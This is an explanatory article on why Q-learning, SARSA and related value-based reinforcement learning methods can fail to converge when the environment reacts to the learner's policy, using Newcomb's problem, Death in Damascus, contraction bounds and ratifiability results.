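# Why Q-learning and other value-based methods fail to settle when the environment reacts to the learned policy

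## Value-based learning and environments that respond to the policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In one large family of methods, called value-based, the program estimates how good each action is, favours the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimates as rewards come in. The best known of these methods is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. If the rules of the environment stay fixed and the program keeps trying every action, its estimates converge to the correct values under fairly mild conditions, and it can use them to choose the best course of action.

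Some environments, however, react to the learner's policy as well as to its individual actions. Other drivers learn how a make of self-driving car behaves at junctions. Viewers work out how a recommendation system will respond to a click, and an opponent in a repeated game adapts to the moves it has seen. Each change in the learner's policy then changes the rewards it is trying to estimate. Learning can cycle endlessly, drift towards worse behaviour or settle on a poor choice.

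### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of a fixed environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992), which gives a detailed proof that the method converges, assumes that the mean reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner chose the action.

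A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward k steps ahead the weight γ^k, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. The true value of an action under a policy, q_π(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking a in s and following π from then on. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the learner's current estimate of the discounted future reward from that action. The distinction matters because in a reactive environment the true values can change while the learner is still estimating them.

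After each step, Q-learning moves one Q-value part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is the reward just received plus γ times the Q-value of the action b that has the highest Q-value in the next state. The step size α is the fraction of the gap between Q(s, a) and the target that the update closes. Suppose Q(s, a) is 4, the reward is 3, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, and the next state offers two actions with Q-values 5 and 1. The target is 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, and the update raises Q(s, a) from 4 to 4 + 0.1 × (7.5 − 4) = 4.35.

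SARSA differs only in replacing the maximum with the Q-value of the action that the learner actually takes next. If that action has Q-value 1, the target is 3.9 and the estimate falls to 3.99. Expected SARSA uses the average over the next actions, each weighted by its probability under the current policy. If the policy takes the better action nine times in ten, this average is 4.6, the target is 7.14 and the new estimate is 4.314. With averaging, the update no longer depends on which next action is sampled. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) identifies the resulting drop in variance as the method's advantage, because it permits larger step sizes and hence faster learning.

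Whether an update uses the maximum next value or the value of the learner's own next action can change which action looks best. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example with γ = 0.9. In one of the states, action r is better for a learner that never explores (75.8 against 74.9), but the other action is better for a learner that explores half the time (58.8 against 58.6), because r leads towards a state where a random move loses a lot of reward. So the policy affects the value of an action even in an ordinary environment, but only through the actions it will choose later. In a problem with one state and γ = 0, later actions don't affect an action's value. Each action's true value is its mean reward, and the three update rules all become Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]. If the values still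 change with the policy, the environment must be the cause, which is why one-state problems are so useful here.

### From Q-values to a policy

The update rule does not specify how the learner picks its actions. The learner has to favour actions with high Q-values to use what it has learned, but it also has to try the others now and then, or it would never discover that it had underrated one.

In the version of epsilon-greedy choice used here, the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With three actions and ε = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. One version that Singh and colleagues describe spreads ε over all the actions, including the greedy one, which would give the leading action a probability of about 0.933. The difference is harmless if the reader knows which version a result uses.

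Softmax choice, or Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 6 and 5. A softmax policy chooses the better one with a probability of about 0.52 at a temperature of 10, about 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and more than 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature therefore makes the policy close to greedy.

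Epsilon-greedy and softmax differ most when Q-values are nearly equal. If two actions have Q-values of 5.01 and 5.00, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 takes the first 90% of the time, and a tiny correction to either estimate can swap the 90% and the 10%. Softmax at temperature 1 gives the first action a probability of about 0.5025 and adjusts it smoothly as the gap changes. The jump is mostly a nuisance in a fixed environment, but when the environment reacts to the policy, a negligible change in the estimates can produce a large change in the rewards.

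Designers often let ε or τ shrink towards zero, slowly enough that the learner still tries every action infinitely often. Singh and colleagues note that the learner's actions may then eventually converge to the best ones, but it adapts more slowly, whereas a learner that explores for ever stays adaptable but never becomes fully greedy.

### When the policy itself is an input

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) formally defines environments that react to the policy. Its Newcomblike decision process, or more plainly a "policy-dependent environment", has finite sets of states and actions and a discount factor, just as a Markov decision process does. However, the transition function T(s, a, π) and the reward function R(s, a, π) depend on the policy as well as the state and action. The reward may also depend on the next state, which this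 shorthand leaves out.

Two learners may take the same action in the same state, even though one takes it there 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. In a Markov decision process, both face the same distribution of rewards and next states, but in a policy-dependent environment the distributions may differ. The definition also assigns a reward to actions that the policy never takes, so it specifies what a learner that always takes one action would have received for taking another. Exploration measures that reward, at least approximately.

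Bell and colleagues mostly study continuous environments, in which small changes in the policy produce small changes in T and R. Their reason is practical. Even an observer with the agent's source code may be unable to compute its exact action probabilities, but can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly. A response based on these samples varies continuously with the policy.

In a Newcomblike decision process, the environment depends on the agent's policy only through its current action probabilities. Other formalisms let the environment use more information about the agent. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that simulate the agent to set its reward. In one example, the agent gets +1 if it would have taken the same action after an identical history with every reward set to zero, and −1 if not, which amounts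 to rewarding it for ignoring rewards. The reward therefore depends on how the agent would have learned from a history that never took place.

### The timid car

The motivating example in Bell and colleagues' paper is an autonomous vehicle that has to arrive quickly and avoid collisions. In a hypothetical trial, the car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers cannot tell which style it is using, so they behave the same way around it on both kinds of day. The careful days bring fewer accidents but somewhat longer trips, and careful driving presumably does better overall.

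Now a company puts thousands of these careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn, from reading about the cars or meeting them every day, that they rarely take risks, and begin to cut in front of them and deny them right of way. Trips take much longer than expected from the trial, and part of the safety gain disappears. The trial measured the value of careful driving when other drivers did not expect it, so it could not have measured its value once they did.

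Some evidence suggests that people do behave this way. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which participants bullied a self-driving car over right of way, and a car that adapted its driving to punish bullying was bullied again much less often. The driving scenario was simplified, so the size of the effect on real roads remains open. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that when Waymo's robotaxis made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. That supports the premise that the cars are timid, but does not show how people react to it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people in San Francisco who obstruct or taunt the cars by exploiting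 the fact that they will not move while a person stands close by. These are anecdotes, and more about harassment than traffic, but they do show people acting on a known rule of the car's policy. SFist adds that Waymo's software has become somewhat more assertive over the years.

### What the environment responds to

An environment can respond to the policy in quite different ways. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) lists predictors, other agents, users, markets and institutions as parties that may form expectations about an agent and act on them. For a learner, these cases differ in which version of its behaviour the expectations are based on.

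A predictor responds to the current policy by reading or sampling its action probabilities, so if the learner changes them, the rewards change at once. T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, π) describe this case literally.

A learning opponent responds to how often the learner has taken each action, perhaps giving more weight to recent actions. A change in the learner's policy affects such an opponent only gradually, as new actions enter the record of past behaviour. In principle, including the whole record in the state would restore an ordinary environment, but a learner whose state description omits the record will observe only that the rewards drift.

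Users or a market may respond to the deployed version of a policy. They adapt to it and keep those habits until a new release gives them reason to change. The environment can therefore look fixed between releases, but it shifts each time the policy is retrained and redeployed.

Suppose an action's reward is 10 times the probability that the other party assigns to it. The learner took this action on 80 of its last 100 steps, its released version takes it half the time, and its newest policy takes it with probability 0.1. Under that newest policy, the same action earns a reward of 1 against a predictor of the policy, 8 against an opponent that goes by the record of past actions, and 5 in a market that has adapted to the released version.

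### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

The test cases are two one-state problems from the philosophical literature on rational choice. Each has two actions and a predictor of the current policy, and γ = 0, so an action's value is its mean reward. The payoffs come from Bell and colleagues.

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and nothing if it expected two-boxing. The formal version uses rewards of 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability, so one-boxing gives an average reward of 10p and two-boxing gives 5 +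 10p.

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing whatever p is, yet the policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p, which rises with p. The best policy therefore always takes one box and earns 10. This policy is not ratifiable, i.e. it uses an action that is not the best one given that the policy is in force, since two-boxing once would have earned 15. A learner that compares actions learns the gap of 5, but its Q-values don't record that both payoffs rise with p. Bell and colleagues read the problem as a simplified version of the car example, where two-boxing corresponds to driving in a way that lets others cut in at no risk to themselves.

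The puzzle depends on the predictor forecasting the policy rather than the individual act. In the more common version, the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot evade it by randomising. Bell and colleagues note that this version is a regular Markov decision process. With 90% accuracy, for instance, one-boxing pays 9 on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 1 = 6, regardless of the agent's policy, so Q-learning would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly while the distribution they draw from remains predictable, e.g. to someone who has the source code.

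In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a traveller must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo and dies if Death is in the same city. Death has already chosen his city based on a prediction of the traveller's policy, so if the traveller goes to Damascus with probability d, Death does too. Survival is worth 10. Going to Damascus then has an expected reward of 10(1 − d) and going to Aleppo has one of 10d, so each city is worth more the less likely the traveller is to choose it. The policy's expected reward is 20d(1 − d), which peaks at 5 when d = 1/2 and falls to 0 when d is 0 or 1.

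| Probability of one-boxing, or of Damascus | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Policy's average in Newcomb's problem | Damascus pays | Aleppo pays | Policy's average in Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.75 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

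In Newcomb's problem, the ranking of the actions by value never changes, but the best policy doesn't choose the top-ranked action. In Death in Damascus, the ranking flips as d passes 1/2, so whichever city the traveller comes to favour becomes the worse choice. The best policy there has to randomise, whereas every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

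Game theory offers another way to describe much of this. A game consists of players, their available strategies, and payoffs that depend on what all of them choose. A strategy may involve chance, so a policy counts as one. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. If Death were a player who earned 10 for meeting the traveller, then in the only Nash equilibrium both would choose each city half the time.

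The car example resembles a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds to it. The car company is the leader and the other drivers are the followers. Bell and colleagues distinguish their model from games because game theory assumes that the other players choose best responses, while a policy-dependent environment may react in any way. They doubt that most people reason rationally about rare and very harmful events such as crashes, and they expect people to rely on a simplified picture of how the car drives. Their version of Death, for example, does not choose a best response. If the traveller chooses Damascus with probability 0.7, Death goes there with the same probability, and under the payoffs above the traveller earns 4.2 on average. A best-responding Death would always go to Damascus, and the traveller would earn 3. A best-responding Death would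 also switch cities abruptly as d passes 1/2, whereas matching the traveller's probability makes the environment continuous.

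## Why the convergence guarantee for fixed environments breaks

Q-learning works in a fixed environment for two reasons. Its update pulls any two sets of Q-values closer together, so the initial values stop mattering. Switching to the actions with the highest true values also never lowers the policy's expected reward. Both reasons rely on the assumption that rewards and transitions stay the same while the policy changes.

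### Why Q-values converge in a fixed environment

Let H(Q) be the average target of the Q-learning update:

H(Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · max_b Q(s′, b)

Here r(s, a) is the mean reward and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The distance ‖Q − Q′‖ between two tables of Q-values is the largest difference between corresponding entries. If no entry differs by more than 10, the highest entries in any state also differ by at most 10. Averaging over next states cannot widen that difference, the mean rewards cancel, and γ scales down what remains. Therefore

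‖H(Q) − H(Q′)‖ ≤ γ · ‖Q − Q′‖

Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, Q\*, and applying the map repeatedly converges to Q\* from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 is at most 9 after one application and below 1 after 22. The condition H(Q\*) = Q\* is the Bellman optimality equation, and a policy that always takes an action with the highest value in Q\* is optimal.

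Q-learning only approximates this process, using noisy samples to partially correct one entry at a time. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) gives the usual conditions under which the approximation is good enough for convergence. The noise must have mean zero and bounded variance, and the step sizes for each entry must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify because their sum is large enough to overcome any initial error, yet they shrink fast enough for the noise to average out.

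The learner's policy may change throughout, but it does not appear in H. It only determines which entries the learner updates and how often. Q-learning can therefore converge even when the policy changes abruptly. In an experiment in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025), it converged in a fixed environment with epsilon-greedy choice and ε = 0.1, although the paper's theory does not cover abrupt policy changes. It failed to converge only when the learner did not explore.

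### When the policy enters the target

In a policy-dependent environment, the target becomes

H(Q)(s, a) = r(s, a, π_Q) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a, π_Q) · max_b Q(s′, b)

where π_Q is the policy that the learner derives from Q. Two tables of Q-values now produce two policies, and so two environments. The mean rewards no longer cancel.

How much damage this does depends on two quantities. The steepness κ is the most the policy can change per unit of change in the Q-values. The sensitivity L is the most the target can change per unit of change in the policy, with the Q-values inside the target held fixed. The distance between two policies is the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, in the state where that sum is largest. The derivation below is not from a published paper, but it is short enough to check by hand.

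Start with Q in the environment that π_Q produces. Replace Q by Q′ in the target but leave the environment alone. The old argument applies, and the target moves by at most γ · ‖Q − Q′‖. Now let the environment respond to π_Q′ as well. The policy has moved by at most κ · ‖Q − Q′‖, so the target moves by at most a further κL · ‖Q − Q′‖. Together,

‖H(Q) − H(Q′)‖ ≤ (γ + κL) · ‖Q − Q′‖

If γ + κL is below 1, H is still a contraction with a single fixed point. Q-learning then converges to that point under the same conditions on noise and step sizes, and the policy settles too. This assumes that the environment responds to the current policy, the rule that turns Q-values into a policy stays the same, and the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

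For softmax, κ = 1/τ, so halving the temperature doubles the steepness. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) proves a bound of 1/τ for Euclidean distance, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) tightens it to half that. κ doesn't include the factor of one half because the policy distance used here adds up the changes in all the action probabilities. The 2025 paper also reports a test that perturbed the action scores of an untrained agent in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. At a temperature of 0.25, the measured steepness reached 1.9996, and the theoretical maximum is 2.

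In Death in Damascus, γ = 0, so the bound depends only on κL. If the probability of choosing Damascus rises by 0.1, that of Aleppo falls by 0.1, so the policy moves by 0.2 and each reward changes by 1. Hence L = 5, and the bound guarantees convergence at temperatures above 5. If the Q-values are 5.05 for Damascus and 4.95 for Aleppo, each is 0.05 from the fixed point at 5. At temperature 10, the new targets are about 4.975 and 5.025, so the error halves. At temperature 1, they are about 4.75 and 5.25, so the error grows fivefold. If the learner replaced its Q-values with these targets at every step, the Damascus value minus the Aleppo value would go from 0.1 to −0.5, then 2.4, then −8.4, and would eventually alternate between values close to 10 and −10. A small step size damps this overshoot, which is why softmax learners can also settle at temperatures that the bound does not cover.

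Greedy choice has no finite steepness κ. With ε = 0.1, Q-values of 5.01 for Damascus and 5.00 for Aleppo give targets of 1 and 9. Swapping the Q-values changes the targets to 9 and 1. Each Q-value has changed by only 0.01, but each target has changed by 8, and the ratio grows without limit as the Q-values get closer. So γ + κL cannot be below 1 for any L above zero.

### How demanding the condition is

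The more weight a learner gives to future rewards, the weaker the feedback must be. With γ = 0.9, κL must be below 0.1, so if only the rewards react to the policy and L is still 5, the temperature has to exceed 50. At a temperature of 50, an action whose Q-value leads by 5 gets a probability of only about 0.525.

Reactions in the transitions can matter even more, because they redirect the learner towards states with different long-run values. Let L_R be the sensitivity of the mean rewards and L_T that of the transition probabilities, again adding up absolute changes. If the rewards span a range D, the Q-values can span D/(1 − γ), and

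L = L_R + γ · L_T · D / (2(1 − γ))

For rewards between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.9, an L_T of only 0.1 adds 4.5 to L, nearly as much as the rewards' entire reaction in Death in Damascus.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Newcomb's problem also has L = 5, so at temperature 1 the bound is 5, which is too large to guarantee convergence. But two-boxing always gives 5 more reward than one-boxing, so the policy stops changing after one application of H, at a one-boxing probability of about 0.007. This policy earns about 5.03 out of a possible 10, so convergence doesn't show that a policy is good.

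The bound also relies on the maximum in Q-learning's target. Expected SARSA's target uses an average instead, which adds a second dependence on the policy. *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* (2024) notes that even in a fixed environment, averaging with softmax probabilities may increase the distance between two sets of Q-values. The bound would then need a larger term in place of γ, unless γ = 0.

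### The same condition in neighbouring fields

The closest published relative of this bound comes from mean-field games, in which each agent faces a population so large that only the distribution of the others' states matters. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020), in *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, study a loop from the population to the optimal Q-values, from there to the policy, and back to the population. They prove that the loop is a contraction if

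(3K/2) · (1 + G/ρ) < 1

K limits how strongly the transition probabilities react to the state, the action and the population, and G limits how far the optimal Q-values move with the population. The parameter ρ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic. If the penalty is an entropy term, ρ acts as the temperature. According to the paper, proofs for ordinary Markov decision processes never need the policy to vary smoothly, but this one does because the policy feeds back into the population. The contraction is proved for population distributions rather than Q-values, so it supports the form of the bound above but not its exact constants.

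Later work on these games has the same dependence on temperature. In *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), the bound on how much the optimal Q-values change with the population does not depend on temperature. Softmax then turns those values into a policy, and the bound on how much the policy changes is inversely proportional to the temperature. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) guarantees contraction when the temperature is sufficiently high, but shows that the resulting equilibria approximate a Nash equilibrium of the original game when it is sufficiently low. A single temperature is not guaranteed to meet both conditions.

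A similar loop can arise in a fixed environment if the learner cannot store a separate value for every state and action. The policy then determines which states dominate the data, and the data determine the approximate values. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes an earlier proof that also requires the policy's steepness to be low enough for the combined map to contract. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) explains that a known example in which SARSA with epsilon-greedy choice keeps switching does not contradict the proof, because epsilon-greedy choice violates the smoothness condition.

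In practice, the sensitivity may be harder to establish than the steepness, because a designer chooses the temperature but has to estimate how other people or programs will react. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) describes such sensitivity assumptions as hard to verify and notes that they fail when other agents play best responses. Best responses can jump, so L has no finite value and no temperature is high enough to satisfy the condition.

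### Why small steps towards a moving target are not enough

With the policy held fixed, a policy-dependent environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so its update is a contraction. When the policy keeps changing, the learner can be pulled towards one fixed point after another and end up outside the range they span. Csáji and Monostori give an example with two maps on the number line, which have fixed points at 1 and −1. Each map brings any two points at least 10% closer together. Applied in turn from 0, however, they produce 1.9, −3.61 and 5.15, because each map overshoots its own fixed point and lands further from the other one. The sequence still stays bounded.

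Csáji and Monostori also prove a weaker guarantee for Q-learning when the environment varies around a fixed base environment. If only the rewards vary, eventually by no more than δ, the Q-values end up within 4δ/(1 − γ)² of the base environment's optimal values. They state this result for changes over time and do not link those changes to the policy. The bound is useful when the environment reacts weakly. With γ = 0 and δ = 0.1, for example, the error is at most 0.4. In Newcomb's problem, the mean rewards vary by up to 5 around their values at p = 1/2, so the bound is 20, which is more than the entire range of rewards. Even when the bound is small, a greedy policy can still switch actions if their values are nearly equal.

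### When a greedy improvement makes the policy worse

The policy improvement theorem concerns the reward that a policy earns. Its proof can start from an identity called the performance difference lemma, which Mandal uses to separate two notions of stability. For policies π and π′ in the same fixed environment,

V(π′) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] · q_π(s, a)

V is a policy's expected discounted reward, and d(s) is the discounted share of time that π′ spends in state s. Suppose π′ differs from π only by moving probability from actions with lower true values under π to actions with higher ones. The sum over actions is then zero or positive in every state. Since the weights d(s) are never negative, V is at least as high for π′ as for π.

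When the environment reacts, V(π) and V(π′) are values in different environments. The change in reward is the improvement that the lemma predicts in the old environment, plus the change in π′'s reward from moving to the new one. The theorem does not cover that second change, which may be negative and outweigh the improvement.

Newcomb's problem has this structure. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 that favours one-boxing does so with probability 0.9, so its policy earns 5 + 5 × 0.9 = 9.5 on average. By exploring, it learns that two-boxing yields 14 and one-boxing yields 9. If the predictor did not react, a policy that two-boxes 90% of the time would earn 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 9 = 13.5, an improvement of 4. But once the learner switches, the predictor fills the opaque box only 10% of the time. Two-boxing then yields 6 and one-boxing yields 1, so the new policy earns 5.5, which falls short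 of 13.5 by 8, twice the predicted improvement.

Once the learner has accurate estimates of the new payoffs, it does not switch back, because two-boxing is still 5 better. It stays at the worse policy it drifted to instead of cycling. Less exploration makes the loss larger. The expected payoff falls from 10 − 5ε to 5 + 5ε, so as ε approaches zero, the loss approaches 5, half the original payoff.

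This calculation assumes that the learner evaluates both actions accurately before each change of policy. The result is the same if it updates both Q-values at every step with their mean rewards and the same step size, since the gap between them then moves steadily towards 5 in favour of two-boxing. A standard Q-learner, however, updates only the action it takes. Just after the switch, the Q-value of one-boxing is still near 9, while frequent two-boxing quickly pulls that of two-boxing towards 6. The learner can therefore return to one-boxing, perhaps many times, before it corrects its outdated estimate of one-boxing.

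In Death in Damascus, the same calculation leaves the traveller's payoff unchanged. A traveller who goes to Damascus 90% of the time earns 1.8, and would earn 8.2 by reversing the probabilities if Death's stayed fixed. But Death reverses his too, so the traveller earns 1.8 again, and the next greedy step switches the traveller's probabilities back.

### Why the optimal policy can violate the Bellman equation

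Bell and colleagues observe that the optimal policy need not satisfy the Bellman optimality equation in these environments. It fails to in Newcomb's problem, so a better method of solving the equation would not find it. For the equation to hold there, the 10 that constant one-boxing earns would have to equal the 15 that a single act of two-boxing would earn under that policy.

With several states, the equation also fails because it treats the choice in each state as a separate problem, in which the values of later states summarise everything that matters about the future. This works in a Markov decision process because changing the choice in one state doesn't affect the rewards or transitions of any other state, but when the environment reacts to the policy, it can affect all of them.

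Suppose a car alternates between junctions A and B, starting at A, with γ = 0.9. At A it can yield, for a reward of 3, or insist on its right of way, for a reward of 2. At B it has no choice, and its reward is 10 times the probability that its policy insists at A, because drivers there know its reputation. A car that always insists has a value of (2 + 0.9 × 10)/(1 − 0.81), or about 57.9. Under that policy, yielding once at A has a value of about 58.9, since one act does not change the policy that the drivers at B respond to. The Bellman comparison therefore favours yielding by 1. If the car switches to always yielding, its reward at B drops to 0 and its value falls to about 15.8. Evaluating single actions more accurately would not help, because the loss at B does not appear in the value of any single action at A.

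As Bell and colleagues point out, the best policy can also depend on where the learner starts, whereas in a Markov decision process some policy is best from every state. Suppose the car has a discount factor of 0, so that only its first reward counts. If it starts at A, its best policy is to yield there, which earns 3. If it starts at B, its best policy is to insist at A, which earns 10 even though no reward it later gets at A counts. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the related point about retraining that the policy that earns the most after the environment has responded need not be optimal in the environment it produces.

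## Which policies a value-based learner can settle on

Without the convergence guarantee, a learner's policy may still settle. If the learner keeps trying every action while its choices become greedy in the long run, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Checking which policies are ratifiable therefore identifies the candidates without simulating the learning process. It does not show whether the learner will reach one of them, or how much reward that policy would bring.

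### Strong and weak ratifiability

Bell and colleagues adapt the idea from philosophical decision theory and distinguish two versions. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every state under consideration, each action it takes with positive probability has the highest true value q_π(s, a). A policy is weakly ratifiable if, in every such state, all actions it takes with positive probability have the same true value, even if an action it never takes would be better. Below, "ratifiable" on its own means strongly ratifiable.

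In a one-state problem, you can check a policy by comparing payoffs. Suppose the traveller in Death in Damascus goes to Damascus with probability 0.7. The payoff is then 3 in Damascus and 7 in Aleppo, and because the policy uses both cities despite their unequal payoffs, it is neither weakly nor strongly ratifiable. At a probability of 1/2, both cities have a payoff of 5 and the policy is strongly ratifiable. Always going to Damascus has a payoff of 0 when Aleppo's would be 10, but this policy is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action. Every other deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable for the same reason, including always one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

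### Why a settled policy must be ratifiable

In their main theorem, Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often, given two assumptions. First, the learner is greedy in the limit, which means the probability that it picks an action whose Q-value is below the highest by any fixed margin goes to zero. Second, its Q-values are accurate in the limit, which means that if its policy converges to some π∞, its Q-values converge to the true values under π∞.

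The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to one that takes some action with probability 0.2, although that action's true value is 3 below the best action's. Because the Q-values approach the true values, the action's Q-value is eventually at least 1.5 below the highest one. If the learner is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking the action then shrinks to zero, so it cannot converge to 0.2.

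The second assumption holds quite widely. If the policy converges in a continuous environment, the rewards and transitions converge too. The learner then faces an almost fixed environment, and the usual contraction argument applies with an extra error that shrinks to zero. The argument covers Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, provided the learner keeps a table with a separate Q-value for each state and action, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and uses step sizes that meet the usual conditions. If a neural network replaces the table, the theorem still applies as long as the network's values converge to the true ones.

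Constant exploration violates the first assumption. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.1 may settle on two-boxing 90% of the time, which is not quite ratifiable because it still one-boxes 10% of the time. A softmax learner at a fixed temperature can settle only on smoothed versions of these policies, which game theorists call quantal response equilibria.

### When the learner stops exploring

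If the learner tries an action only finitely often, its Q-value for that action may stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues show that a policy that converges must still be weakly ratifiable, as long as the Q-values become accurate for the actions that the learner takes infinitely often.

This weaker condition allows both excellent and terrible policies. Suppose a learner in Newcomb's problem starts with Q-values of 10 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, and never explores. It takes one box and receives 10 every time. It stays with this policy, which is the best one, because it never corrects its estimate for two-boxing, which would now yield 15. However, a traveller who starts with Q-values of 0 for Damascus and −1 for Aleppo, and who never explores, will meet Death in Damascus every day. Switching off exploration is therefore not a general remedy.

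In some environments, a value-based learner that meets the theorem's assumptions can settle only on policies with large negative rewards, however it explores. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, in which the policy takes the first with probability p. The first action gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and the second gives −100(p − 1/2)². The first always gives 1 more, but both rewards fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mix. The policy's average reward is p − 100(p − 1/2)², which peaks at 0.5025 when p = 0.505. At that point, the first action gives 0.9975 and the second gives −0.0025, so the optimal policy is not even weakly ratifiable. The only weakly ratifiable policies are the two deterministic ones, whose average rewards are −24 and −25.

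### Why a continuous environment has a ratifiable policy

Every continuous environment with finitely many states and actions has at least one ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to show that finite games have equilibria.

Take any policy π and hold the environment's response to it fixed, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. Let B(π) be the set of policies that are optimal in it from every state. A policy is ratifiable in every state exactly when it belongs to its own set, i.e. when π is in B(π). Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a fixed point under these conditions:

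- The set of all policies is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. It is, because a policy is a table of probabilities, and averaging two such tables gives another one.
- B(π) is never empty and always convex. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy, and if several actions are optimal in a state, so is any mixture of them.
- B has a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of policies converges to π, and a sequence of optimal replies to them converges to λ, then λ is an optimal reply to π. Continuity ensures this, because the actions' values cannot jump in the limit.

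In Death in Damascus, B contains only "always Damascus" when the traveller's probability d of going there is below 1/2, and only "always Aleppo" when d is above 1/2. When d is 1/2, both cities have the same expected reward, so B contains every policy, including the even mix. The proof shows that a fixed point exists, but it involves no learning and doesn't show how to reach it.

### How existence can fail without continuity

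Suppose Death reacts only to which city the policy is more likely to choose. He goes to Damascus if d is at least 1/2, and to Aleppo otherwise. If d is at least 1/2, the reward is 0 in Damascus and 10 in Aleppo, so a ratifiable policy would never go to Damascus, but then d would be 0. If d is below 1/2, the rewards are reversed, so a ratifiable policy would always go to Damascus, but then d would be 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no policy is ratifiable, and no learner that meets the theorem's assumptions can settle.

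The closed-graph condition fails here because the optimal reply is to always go to Damascus when d is just below 1/2, but to always go to Aleppo when d is exactly 1/2. If Death tossed a coin at d = 1/2, both cities would give an expected reward of 5, and the even mix would be ratifiable again. A ratifiable policy can therefore exist without continuity, although continuity guarantees one.

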